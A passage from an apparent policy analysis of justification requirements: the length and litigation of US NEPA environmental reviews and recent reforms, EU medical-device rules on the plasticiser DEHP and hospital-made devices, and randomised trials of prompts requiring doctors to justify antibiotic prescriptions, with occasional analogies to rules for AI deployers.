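Most of the earliest impact statements were under 15 pages. The Sandy Butte statement had almost 150 pages of text, plus appendices. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of about 450, according to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. Those completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, with a median of three and a half. A few very large reviews raise both averages. The early statements are a poor model, since an agency can't seriously compare several dam designs in 15 pages.

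Fear of lawsuits is the usual explanation for the growth. An agency doesn't know which omission a challenger will seize on, and an unnecessary chapter harms it far less than a cancelled approval, so it covers everything. Stephenson's argument that a long, polished explanation can signal a worthwhile policy doesn't apply well here, because if every agency writes hundreds of pages to protect itself against lawsuits, a judge can learn very little about the project from the length.

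Impact statements have probably grown longer for reasons besides litigation. Agencies also use them to report on endangered species, water quality and other matters covered by later laws, and there is more science to describe. In 2023 Congress capped them at 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and set a two-year deadline for completing them. The cap excludes appendices, so an agency can comply by moving material into them.

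Longer statements might be worth the trouble if they predicted a project's effects well. In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Culhane, Friesema and Beecher compared 239 forecasts from 29 statements with what later happened. Only about 30% were clearly accurate. Few were plainly wrong, largely because so many were too vague to be tested. An agency that forecasts only that a project "may affect" water quality protects itself from embarrassment, much as a company does with boilerplate.

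NEPA doesn't generally require agencies to check their forecasts afterward, so they have little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Some federal agencies now also have to write impact assessments for AI, where this problem would be easier to fix. A hospital can find out within weeks whether its triage software is missing emergencies, whereas a dam's full effect on a river may take decades to appear.

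NEPA's defenders reply that critics are describing a tiny share of decisions made under the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of NEPA decisions were categorical exclusions and under 1% were full environmental impact statements. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, estimated that about one decision in 450 leads to litigation.

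These figures show that NEPA does not delay most government actions, but they are much weaker evidence about the large projects that need full statements. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) cites research by Resources for the Future, which found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects with full statements faced court challenges. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others. The lawsuits may not account for the whole 15-month gap, because opponents are more likely to sue over large or controversial projects, which would probably have taken longer anyway.

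Joule Post also reports a Breakthrough Institute review of 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024), in a memo favouring reform, put the average time to resolve a lawsuit over an impact statement at 4.2 years. Disputes that reach an appeals court are likely to be among the longest, so the Breakthrough Institute's 3.9-year average shouldn't be applied to every lawsuit.

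The high success rate could mean that many of the lawsuits were weak, or that agencies did careful work because they expected to be sued. Either way, a project can be delayed four years even when the agency wins. In the earlier model, this delay adds to the cost of explaining, *c*, for both well-founded and ill-founded projects. For example, it may harm a wind farm with a sound review as much as a pipeline with a poor one.

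### Changing a project to avoid the full statement

Because full statements are slow and expensive, agencies try to avoid them. One way is to change a project until its effects are no longer significant. The agency can then stop at the short assessment and issue a mitigated finding of no significant impact.

Around 1980, the mining company ASARCO wanted to drill for mineral samples in Montana's Cabinet Mountains, where a small population of grizzly bears lived. Government biologists thought the original plan could endanger the bears. The Forest Service added measures to protect them, including limits on when the company could drill, and concluded that the project no longer needed a full environmental impact statement. A federal appeals court accepted that conclusion in 1982.

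This looks like scope exit, since the Forest Service avoided the heavier duty by arranging for the rule not to cover the case. But the bears got protection that the original plan lacked, without years of paperwork. In the model, a deployer pays *e* to escape the duty by relabelling its purchase. Here *e* included the cost of making the project less harmful, so the rule could improve conduct even though the agency never wrote the document it required.

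The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen has drawn attention to this incentive, and Biber agrees that it can benefit the environment. If it often works as it did in Montana, mitigated findings may be NEPA's main success, and studies of full statements will miss most of what the law achieves. It is unclear how often it does. The Government Accountability Office found that most agencies didn't routinely collect data on how many reviews of each type they carried out, let alone on how many projects they had altered to avoid a full statement.

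An agency can issue the finding on the assumption that a developer will replant a wetland, then never visit the site. In 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies to rely on mitigation only if they committed to carrying it out, and to monitor the results. The finding doesn't seem to be an evasion if the conditions bind the developer and someone checks them, but conditions that exist only in the file don't change the project.

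Even when a mitigated finding works, the public usually gets less opportunity to comment, and the agency compares alternatives in less depth. Biber also warns that agencies may abandon useful projects, such as managing forests to reduce the risk of fire, to avoid the full statement, which is a form of reflexive compliance.

The same thing could happen with a hospital's triage software. Suppose a hospital has to justify a less-assured system only if the software decides the order in which patients are seen. The hospital could avoid this duty by having a nurse assess every patient and use the software as a second opinion. Patients are safer and the rule has worked if the nurse has time to disagree with the software. But if the nurse has forty patients waiting and approves whatever appears on the screen, the software still decides the order in practice, and the hospital no longer has to justify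 using it.

### Less to fear from the courts

Since 2025 the Supreme Court, the White House and Congress have each weakened the threat of review.

The Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the railway after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval, ruling that the board hadn't adequately examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway might lead to. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent.

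The ruling limits how far agencies must study separate but related projects, gives them more discretion over their analysis and narrows judicial review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025). In the model, it lowers *q*, the chance that the reviewer rejects the explanation. The court also said that a flawed statement doesn't always justify cancelling an approval, particularly if there is no reason to think that a better one would have changed the agency's decision. Agencies have begun to rely on the ruling. Waters reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cited it when changing one of its requirements for environmental analysis.

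According to a summary by BCSE, a clean-energy business group, a January 2025 executive order told the Council on Environmental Quality to propose rescinding its NEPA regulations for all federal agencies. The council withdrew them that April. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and some have made it optional to publish a draft statement for comment. No government-wide rule now requires agencies to name the environmentally preferable alternative. Challengers can still sue, but they have to rely on the statute's brief wording or on the agency's own procedures.

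Congress then changed what happens when an agency loses. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, as announced in the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Large business groups, many unions and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries supported it, according to Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, while many large environmental groups lobbied against it. Joule Post describes these changes to NEPA lawsuits:

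| | Before the act | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to sue | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone claiming injury from the agency's action | People who raised the issue during the comment period and allege direct harm |
| If the court finds the review inadequate | It could cancel the approval or halt construction | The agency corrects the review while the project goes ahead |
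| Preliminary injunction | Available for a likely NEPA violation | Not available for a NEPA violation alone |

The shorter deadline may be the least important change, though it has attracted the most attention. David Bookbinder (2026) strongly opposed the bill in his memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, but considered 150 days more than enough for anyone who had followed the review. He objected more to the limit on who can sue. If one group raises a problem in its comments but decides not to sue, another group that didn't raise it can't sue over it, however serious the problem turns out to be. This rule applies only to projects whose comment periods come after the act, according to the ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*.

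The new remedy is the most important change. An agency that lost in court used to face a delay that could ruin its project, but now it faces more paperwork while construction continues. In the model, *L* has fallen so far that *qL* is small even if the agency is almost certain to lose. Bookbinder expects agencies to put minimal effort into their reviews as a result. Writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that without meaningful remedies in court, NEPA will be nearly impossible to enforce, especially against agencies acting in bad faith.

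Both writers campaigned against the bill, and it is only days old, so nobody has evidence of its effects. But their prediction follows from the incentives, and Taylor's research makes it more plausible. A fisheries scientist inside the Corps can no longer tell a project manager that a weak analysis might stop the dam. If a full statement carries less risk, agencies also have less reason to alter projects to avoid one.

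Bookbinder also suggests that the change is smaller than it looks. Judges know that an agency that must redo its analysis will probably reach the same decision, so they had already become much more reluctant to cancel approvals, especially after *Seven County*.

Supporters of the act also have a good argument. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) describes NEPA reviews as burdensome and vulnerable to litigation, and the delays affected good projects as well as bad ones. But the new remedy is equally indiscriminate, because it protects a project with a dishonest review as fully as one whose review has a minor omission. Congress could have let judges halt a project only if a proper analysis might have changed the decision. *Seven County* had already moved the law in that direction.

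The bill keeps some of the old procedure. The Institute for Progress says that it writes public comment into the statute, which matters more now that the regulations are gone. Courts can still issue injunctions under other environmental laws. The Senate text, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Capito, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also states that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome," as the Supreme Court held in the ski resort case.

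Agencies now face greater consequences for being late than for being wrong. Under the bill as introduced, if an agency missed a deadline, the senior career staff responsible would have to spend at least half of their working week on the overdue work. The head of the agency couldn't travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the work was finished. The bill had no comparable penalty for a useless analysis delivered on time. Bookbinder doubts that the deadline penalties are constitutional.

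The bill also made it easier to avoid writing a new review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), an agency could combine several categorical exclusions for one project, or rely on an equivalent review by a state, a tribe or another federal programme. Agencies could also reuse analysis from a "different but similar project," according to the Democrats' summary. This can prevent pointless repetition, but it can also let an agency attach one project's review to another, which is close to boilerplate.

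Officials had already tried this with the first data centre approved on federal land, in Nevada, by using a review completed for a solar power plant. Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports that an Interior Department appeals board put the approval on hold in September 2026, finding that environmental groups were likely to show a NEPA violation. Under the new law, the outcome of a similar dispute may depend on how closely a data centre resembles a solar plant.

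## Medical devices in Europe: hazardous plasticisers and hospital-made devices

An American agency could approve a harmful project as long as it had studied the harm first. European law on medical devices goes further in two cases, forbidding a disfavoured option unless there are good grounds for choosing it. A company that puts certain hazardous chemicals into a device must show why the alternatives are unsuitable. A hospital that makes its own device or laboratory test must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Because the hospital is also the user, its duty is the closest existing precedent for a rule about AI deployers.

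Both duties come from regulations that the EU adopted in 2017, one for medical devices and one for diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). Before a company can sell a riskier product, a certifying body (a "notified body" in EU law) has to assess it. The company can then add the CE mark and sell the product throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counted 51 certifying bodies for devices and 19 for diagnostics. These bodies are independent and charge makers fees. Unlike shareholders and judges, they see the justification before the product goes on sale.

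### Why blood bags contain a hazardous chemical

Manufacturers often make blood bags and medical tubing from PVC, a stiff plastic that they soften with a plasticiser. The usual one is DEHP, one of a family of chemicals called phthalates, which can make up 30% to 40% of softened PVC by weight. DEHP binds only weakly to the plastic, so some leaks into the blood or fluid and then into the patient. EU regulators class it as toxic to reproduction and as a hormone disruptor. Food is most people's largest source of DEHP, but a massive transfusion, dialysis or neonatal intensive care can raise a patient's exposure considerably.

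Annex I, section 10.4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) restricts substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or that disrupt hormones, in device parts that enter the body or carry fluids, medicines or gases to or from it. Such a part may contain more than 0.1% of one of these substances by weight only if the maker justifies its presence and declares it on the label. At 30%, the plasticiser DEHP is at 300 times the threshold, so a company can't avoid the duty by using slightly less.

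The EU's Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks (SCHEER) worked out what a justification should contain. It first published its method in *Guidelines on the benefit-risk assessment of the presence of phthalates* (2019) and changed it little in *Update of the Guidelines on the benefit-risk assessment* (2024). The industry treats the guidelines as mandatory for phthalates, according to *Framework for benefit-risk assessment of endocrine disruptors* (Bisazza, 2019), a presentation for the trade association MedTech Europe.

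### From a long list to a decision

Suppose a company sells a PVC bag for storing red blood cells. It should assemble a team that includes a materials scientist, a toxicologist and a clinician. The team begins by measuring how much DEHP the bag contains and describing what it does. DEHP softens the plastic and also stabilises the red cells, so fewer burst in storage. In tubing, it only has to keep the tube flexible without kinking. The company may therefore be able to justify DEHP in the bag but not in the attached tube.

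The team then estimates exposure in a realistic worst case, separately for each group of patients. An adult who needs many units of blood and a premature baby are different cases, and blood donors count as well. One way to express the risk is to compare exposure with a dose that toxicologists regard as safe:

*ratio* = *E* ÷ (*N* ÷ *U*)

*E* is the patient's exposure, *N* is the highest dose that caused no observed harm in studies, and *U* is an uncertainty factor that allows for differences between those studies and real patients. In an invented example, if *N* is 5,000 units a day and *U* is 100, the safe dose is 50 units a day, and a patient who receives 200 has a ratio of 4. Any ratio above 1 is a potential concern but not conclusive, because some safe doses assume daily exposure for life, whereas a transfusion lasts hours and may keep the patient alive.

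The company then carries out an analysis of alternatives, a technique that regulators could adapt for AI purchases. It draws up a long list, which has to go beyond other plasticisers and should include other plastics, different designs, such as a coating, and different medical treatments. It then screens each candidate for function, performance, toxicity and availability to produce a shortlist, and records why it dropped the others. The 2024 update suggests assessing at least three alternatives in depth and calls for a justification if there are fewer. A company that finds no alternative should describe how it searched.

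The shortlist keeps the work manageable, which is why the committee put more emphasis on it in 2024. It is also the easiest step to abuse. A company that wants to keep using DEHP has a reason to shortlist alternatives that will compare badly with it, and a reviewer needs to know the field well to notice that a strong candidate is missing. The order of the steps gives some protection, because the company has to set out and defend its criteria before it screens anything. But a company that has sold the same bag for twenty years made its choice long ago. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had already taken a position put their effort into defending it, and this company's team may do the same.

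Finally, the team compares DEHP with the shortlisted alternatives in a table, with rows for function, clinical benefit, leakage, exposure, hazards, technical feasibility and confidence in the evidence. If an alternative works at least as well and carries less risk, the guidelines say that using DEHP "is not acceptable." In other cases, a small loss of function may be worth accepting for a large reduction in risk, or a very large clinical benefit may outweigh a toxic hazard. The guidelines give no formula for these trade-offs, but the company has to explain its value judgements. It may also keep DEHP if nobody can supply enough of the alternative in time.

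This document is much more demanding than a paragraph in an annual report. Each row needs a measurement or an admission that there isn't one, which makes boilerplate harder to write. In Chen and Libgober's experiment, a structured cost-benefit exercise reduced party bias, while short written explanations left it almost unchanged. The format here is closer to the cost-benefit exercise.

Many of the rows are hard to fill, though. In 2019 SCHEER noted a "considerable lack of data" about possible alternatives, and five years later it found that adequate data were still often missing. In 2015 an earlier EU committee had found too little information on the risks of many DEHP substitutes to accept them as alternatives.

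So ignorance about the alternatives helps companies justify using DEHP. With the triage software, the default is the well-tested product and the rival is the unknown. With plasticisers it is partly the other way round, because toxicologists know DEHP's hazards well and know less about some of its substitutes. Caution is reasonable here, since replacing a known hazard with an unknown one could make patients worse off. Some possible substitutes are themselves phthalates that regulators may later class as hazardous. But someone has to pay for the missing studies, and a company whose justification depends on the lack of good alternatives has little reason to do so. In 2019 and again in 2024, SCHEER encouraged manufacturers to produce better data.

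### The certifying body's review

The company includes its justification in the device's technical documentation, which the certifying body reviews. According to Bisazza, the assessment ends with the company either continuing to use the substance, with a label, or replacing it. A company that fails to persuade the certifying body can't sell the device in the EU. The loss after a rejection, *L* in the earlier model, is therefore the whole European market for that product.

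It is less clear how high *q*, the chance of rejection, is. Certifying bodies depend on fees from the companies they assess, and the Commission's evaluation of the 2017 regulations found that these bodies don't all apply the requirements in the same way. BioMed Alliance's *Medical societies’ position on the MDR/IVDR Revision Proposal* (2026), written for 34 European medical societies, reports that most of the published opinions of the EU's expert panels on innovative and high-risk devices found serious deficiencies in the clinical evidence, yet every one of the devices got its CE mark. That evidence is about how well devices work, not what they contain, and it comes from an alliance campaigning for stricter standards. But it gives reason to doubt that certifying bodies reject every weak case for DEHP. Technical files are not public, so outsiders can't count the rejections.

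A company may also refer to an existing justification for an equivalent device, provided the data behind it are available. This makes sense for two nearly identical tubes. In other cases, whether it makes sense depends largely on how similar the devices are, as it does when American agencies reuse environmental reviews.

The Commission's 2025 proposal would reduce scrutiny further. For low-to-medium and medium-to-high risk devices, a certifying body would check the documentation of one representative device for a group, a category or a company's entire portfolio. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, although periodic reviews would continue. If the proposal passes, people outside the company will read fewer of its justifications.

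### Whether DEHP use fell

A good test would measure how much DEHP European devices contained each year before and after the duty took effect in May 2021, and compare it with similar products outside the rule. No such data series seems to be public. In 2019 and again in 2024, SCHEER called DEHP the most widely used phthalate in medical devices, but this doesn't show how much was used.

Platelet bags are the clearest case of substitution. SCHEER reports that makers have almost completely replaced DEHP in them, although the connecting tubes and ports still contain it. The committee relies on papers from 2012 and 2014, so the change came before the regulation. Makers also had a practical reason to switch, because platelets need a bag that lets oxygen and carbon dioxide through, and bags with other plasticisers do this better. For red cells, where DEHP has a benefit, some alternatives are in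 use but progress has been slower.

Even a clear fall in the use of the plasticiser DEHP since 2021 wouldn't show that the justification duty worked, because the EU chemicals law REACH was also discouraging its use. Under REACH, nobody may use a listed substance after its "sunset date" unless a regulator has authorised the use or is still considering an application made in time. DEHP in medical devices used to be exempt, but *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/2045* (2021) ended the exemption, with applications due by 27 November 2023 and a sunset date in May 2025.

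Both regimes require companies to answer similar questions about alternatives, but they differ in what happens if a company does nothing. A company that relies on section 10.4 writes its own justification for a certifying body that it pays. Under REACH, the use becomes illegal on a fixed date unless the company has applied to a public authority. A company that designed a DEHP-free bag in 2022 may have been responding to either rule or both.

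Less than two weeks before applications were due, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/2482* (2023) moved the application deadline to 1 January 2029 and the sunset date to 1 July 2030. The Commission explained that many devices were still on sale under certificates issued before the new device regulations. The EU had extended those certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028 because certifying bodies couldn't keep up. Replacing DEHP might have counted as a "significant change" to a device, and the company would then have lost the extension and needed a new certificate before it could sell the safer version.

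For those companies, the preferred option had become the commercially riskier one. In the model, the risk of losing the certificate adds to *B*, the value of staying with the disfavoured choice. Because of the extensions, some DEHP devices on the market may never have been subject to the section 10.4 test.

Ten other phthalates offer a rough comparison. According to CIRS Group's *ECHA Believes the Uses of Ten Phthalates have been Largely Phased Out*, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which helps to run REACH, concluded that companies in the EU had largely stopped using them. Seven had reached their sunset date in July 2020. ECHA bases such findings on authorisations, company registrations and product notifications. The result is consistent with the idea that an approaching ban changes an industry's behaviour more than a duty to justify does. But these phthalates have different uses, and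 some may have been easier to replace.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025) transfers the job of writing future guidelines on the justification duty from SCHEER to ECHA, and extends section 10.4 to a newer official category of hormone disruptors. With one agency working on both regimes, companies may at least get more consistent advice about which alternatives count.

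### Hospitals that make their own devices

A hospital laboratory might develop a genetic test for a disease so rare that no company sells one, or a hospital's engineers might write software for its emergency department. Article 5(5) of both regulations lets hospitals do this without a certificate, as long as the device meets the general safety requirements and the hospital satisfies a list of conditions. The hospital must have a quality management system, learn from its experience with the device and correct any problems. It may not produce the device on an industrial scale or pass it to another organisation. Laboratories must also meet ISO 15189, an international quality standard, or national rules on quality.

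The most important condition here is that the hospital must explain in its records why no equivalent product on sale would meet its patients' particular needs, or why none would do so "at the appropriate level of performance." The professional body LabMed gives this wording for diagnostics, and the regulation on devices has the same condition.

This wording gives a hospital two possible grounds: nothing equivalent is on sale, or what is on sale doesn't perform well enough for these patients. A lower price isn't a ground, and convenience doesn't seem to be one either. BioMed Alliance says that some laboratories make their own tests so that they will work with existing systems, but that would count only if it affected how well the test served patients.

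On paper this is a true burden of justification, since a hospital without a good case may not use its device. But no certifying body is involved, and the national authority sees the justification only if it asks. The hospital must publish a declaration, but this only has to identify the hospital and the device and state whether the device meets the safety requirements. It need not include the comparison with marketed products. In the model, *L* is high because the hospital could lose the right to use its device, but *q* may be close to zero for a hospital that nobody inspects.

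If the hospital with the crowded emergency department writes its own triage software and the software counts as a medical device, the hospital has to survey the products on sale and explain why none of them would meet its needs. A duty on AI deployers would require nearly the same comparison, and the EU AI Act contains some similar wording.

However, a hospital that buys certified software does not have to explain its choice, even if another certified product has much stronger evidence behind it. Certification sets a minimum standard and does not rank the products that meet it. Article 5(5) is therefore a precedent for rules on whether to make or buy a device, but not on which certified device to buy.

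### A condition that may disappear before it starts

For devices, the condition has applied since May 2021. For diagnostics, the EU postponed it to May 2028 and then again to the end of 2030, even though most of the regulation on diagnostics took effect in 2022. The Commission now wants to remove it for diagnostics and soften it for devices:

| | Hospital-made devices, including software | Hospital-made diagnostic tests |
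|---|---|---|
| Duty to show that no equivalent product is available | In force since 2021 | Postponed to the end of 2030 |
| The same duty under the proposal | Stays, but the hospital may use its device for up to ten more years once it learns of a suitable product | Deleted |
| Passing the device to another hospital | Forbidden now; allowed under the proposal for reasons of public health, patient health or patient safety | The same |

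The Commission justifies the deletion by pointing to the importance of hospital-made tests in public health emergencies. BioMed Alliance gives the example of COVID-19, when hospitals developed tests and shared them before industry had a certified equivalent. But a hospital in that position could satisfy the existing condition by stating in one sentence that no equivalent is on sale. The ban on sharing was the greater obstacle, and the proposal deals with that separately. The need for tests in emergencies is therefore a poor reason to drop the condition for routine tests outside them.

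The ten-year period for devices gives a hospital that likes its own device a reason not to look for alternatives, because the period starts when the hospital "becomes aware" that a marketed product can meet its patients' needs. Stephenson makes a similar point about agencies that stop investing in expertise when learning more can't help them. Ten years is also a long time for software. A hospital could still be using its triage program after several generations of better-tested products had been released and replaced.

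The same reform would introduce a requirement that manufacturers justify describing a device as single-use. BioMed Alliance thinks this could lead to a more careful assessment of which devices hospitals can safely reuse.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, recorded broad support among national governments, though several worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications. It projected a European Parliament vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) later reported that Parliament would vote in December. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the Parliament's health committee had adopted its position. The governments and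 the Parliament still have to agree on a text.

### How many tests the condition would affect

Laboratories complain mainly about the administrative work. BioMed Alliance says that it discourages them from developing new tests, and the European laboratory medicine federation, EFLM, lists removing the justification requirement among the proposal's key improvements. Neither estimates how much the requirement costs laboratories. The Commission estimates that its reforms would save more than €3 billion a year, but that figure covers the whole package. The Commission decided that an impact assessment was neither necessary nor appropriate, so there is no official estimate of how removing the requirement would affect patients.

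A case study of a large Belgian university hospital, published in 2020 and cited by BioMed Alliance, found that the hospital's laboratories had made 47% of the tests they offered, and that 72% of those had no alternative on the market. For every 100 tests offered, the hospital would therefore have to write 47 justifications, about 34 for tests with no alternative and 13 for tests with one. The condition could change the hospital's choice in at most those 13 cases. In specialised laboratories, the share of hospital-made tests can reach 80% to 90%.

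One hospital can't represent all of Europe, and the market has changed since 2020. But the figures suggest that the rule could require less paperwork. A laboratory could record in one line that no alternative exists, and write a full comparison only when there is one.

There are no good data on tests withdrawn because of the condition. For diagnostics such data could hardly exist, because the condition doesn't apply yet. A laboratory that has already dropped a test may have done so in anticipation, because of the quality requirements that do apply, or because a better product became available. The condition has applied to devices for five years, but the public declarations list only what hospitals still make, not what they abandoned or never began, so we can't tell from them whether the condition led hospitals to buy certified products. There is also no evidence on whether patients did better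 as a result.

### Whether the certified product is the better one

One reason for the condition is that someone outside the company has checked a certified product. Many hospitals also use it, so a fault affecting one patient in a thousand may come to light, and the maker must report serious incidents. A hospital that uses its own test on thirty patients a year may never notice such a fault, and it is judging its own work. Without the condition, any hospital that found certified products too expensive could make its own and escape certification, which would be a large, legal scope exit. The manufacturers' association, MedTech Europe (2026), supports simpler rules for hospitals provided they safeguard CE marking. Its members would lose sales if hospitals made more of their own products, but that doesn't make the argument for the condition wrong.

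Critics object that there is often no certified product for patients with rare diseases. They are right, and the regulations have probably made the problem worse. The Commission's own evaluation found that niche products had become less available, and BioMed Alliance reports that devices for rare conditions, and especially for children, have disappeared because certification costs too much. But this is a weaker argument against the condition than it sounds, because a hospital whose patients have no alternative meets the condition almost automatically. It loses some staff time but can keep using its test.

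The objection is stronger where a certified product exists but isn't very good. BioMed Alliance cites an EU-funded project that found insufficient clinical evidence for high-risk devices in cardiology, orthopaedics and diabetes care. It also cites a 2026 pilot study of external quality schemes, in which an outside organiser checks laboratories' results. Where laboratories measured the same substance with both hospital-made and certified tests, the hospital-made tests did no worse. The study covered routine measurements, where alternatives exist and the condition would matter. However, it was only a pilot, and accurate readings don't necessarily lead to better outcomes for patients.

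This evidence makes a fair case for dropping the condition in accredited laboratories. They already have outside assessors and external quality schemes, which test performance directly, whereas the justification only shows that the laboratory looked at the market. BioMed Alliance wants to remove the condition for hospital-made devices too, particularly software. The same argument doesn't apply to software, because Article 5(5) doesn't require a hospital's software team to have similar accreditation. If the condition were removed, a hospital could write its own triage program and use it on patients without anyone outside the hospital having compared it with anything else.

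A hospital may have to argue that its own device is better than a certified product whose test results it isn't allowed to see. Makers' clinical evaluation reports are confidential. Companies and researchers apply to run more than 1,300 clinical investigations of devices in Europe each year, but BioMed Alliance could find only four investigation reports published since the rules took effect in 2021.

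## Written justification for antibiotic prescriptions: randomised trials

Company codes, environmental reviews and device rules applied to everyone within their scope, so it is hard to tell what organisations would have done without them. The effect of asking for written reasons is easier to isolate in several American trials, where researchers randomly chose which clinics or clinicians to ask, then counted what doctors prescribed or ordered. If the doctors who were asked prescribed or ordered differently from those who were not, the request was probably responsible.

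The best-known trial dealt with antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause the vast majority of these infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. An unnecessary course can have side effects and helps resistant bacteria spread. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues noted in the trial's published plan, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (2013), that teaching doctors the guidelines had achieved only modest results. Many doctors may know the guidelines and prescribe anyway, partly because they feel that patients expect it.

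### What appeared on the screen

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a cold and orders an antibiotic through the clinic's electronic records. An alert summarises the guideline in one line, for example that antibiotics are not indicated for such infections. If the doctor cancels the order, nothing more happens.

A doctor who still wants to prescribe has to tick a box and type a reason, rather than choose one from a menu. The alert warns that the text will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it. If the doctor types nothing, the prescription still goes through, but the record will show the line "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." The alert doesn't appear for patients with certain other illnesses, to whom the guideline may not apply.

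This is comply-or-explain because nobody can refuse the prescription. The reviewers are colleagues, who understand the medicine and may open the record anyway when they next see the patient. If a doctor leaves the box empty, the default line records that no reason was given, whereas a company that doesn't explain a departure can hope that nobody notices.

### Seven points, not eighteen

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder, Fox and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of an 18-month trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomised whole practices because doctors who share a building might influence each other.

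The trial tested two other measures alongside the justification prompt, and a practice could receive any combination of the three or none. Under "suggested alternatives," clinicians saw a list of other treatments for the patient's symptoms. Under "peer comparison," they received regular emails about their own prescribing. The 10% with the lowest rates were told they were top performers, and the rest were told that they were not and that they were prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics. All the practices, including the controls, got a short online course on the guidelines.

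The table shows the percentage of visits for these infections at which the clinician prescribed an antibiotic:

| | Start | Month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls (course only) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |

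Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the practices with the justification prompt and by 11 points in the control practices. If the rate in the justification practices had fallen only as much as in the controls, it would have ended at about 12.2%. It ended at 5.2%, so the prompt accounts for about 7 points, or two-fifths of the fall, rather than the full 18 that a study without a control group would have suggested.

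Seven points is still a large effect, because the prompt removed more than half of the unnecessary prescriptions that would have remained without it. The interval runs from about a quarter to three-quarters.

Peer comparison also clearly did better than the controls. Suggested alternatives did not, though its estimated effect was only two points smaller than the justification prompt's and the two intervals overlap heavily. The trial therefore shows that asking for reasons works better than a course alone, but not that it works better than listing other treatments.

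### The pilot

Before the main trial, the same research group tested all three measures on 28 clinicians at a single Chicago clinic. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) found no effect from the justification prompt. The odds of an unnecessary prescription were 0.98 times as high with the prompt as without it (confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29).

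That interval is too wide to rule out a useful effect or a harmful one. The prompt also had very little room to reduce prescribing further, because the rate across all 28 clinicians fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before the pilot to 5.2% during it, whether or not they faced the prompt. Among ten doctors at the same clinic who weren't in the pilot, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%.

Persell and colleagues think the participants changed mainly because they knew someone was studying their prescriptions. They had also taken the course and received up to $300 a month. Volunteers may have been keener to improve from the start, although their earlier prescribing rates did not differ significantly from those of the ten who did not take part.

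Clinicians in the main trial's control practices also knew that researchers were watching, so they were already under a mild form of accountability. The 7-point difference is the effect the prompt had on top of that. The effect might be larger in an ordinary clinic where nobody is watching, or smaller if doctors there assume that nobody reads their justifications.

Other researchers had not repeated the result by September 2019. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) reviewed the literature up to that date and found only these two trials of justification prompts. Peer comparison has been tested far more often, and its average effect is smaller than the antibiotic trial suggests. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* (Tang, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) combined 116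 trials that used colleagues' behaviour or opinions to influence health workers. On average, these interventions improved clinical behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations, a small effect, though results varied widely.

### Changing the diagnosis instead

The alert depends on the diagnosis the doctor enters. A doctor who wants to prescribe without explaining could record a bacterial infection, which would also remove the visit from the trial's main results. This scope exit would make the alert look successful even though patients still received the same antibiotics.

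The pilot checked for relabelling by comparing the mix of diagnoses before and during the study. The share of respiratory visits with a diagnosis that doesn't call for antibiotics rose slightly, from 26.0% to 28.7%, whereas widespread relabelling would have lowered it. Prescribing for sinusitis and sore throats, where antibiotics are sometimes right, also fell.

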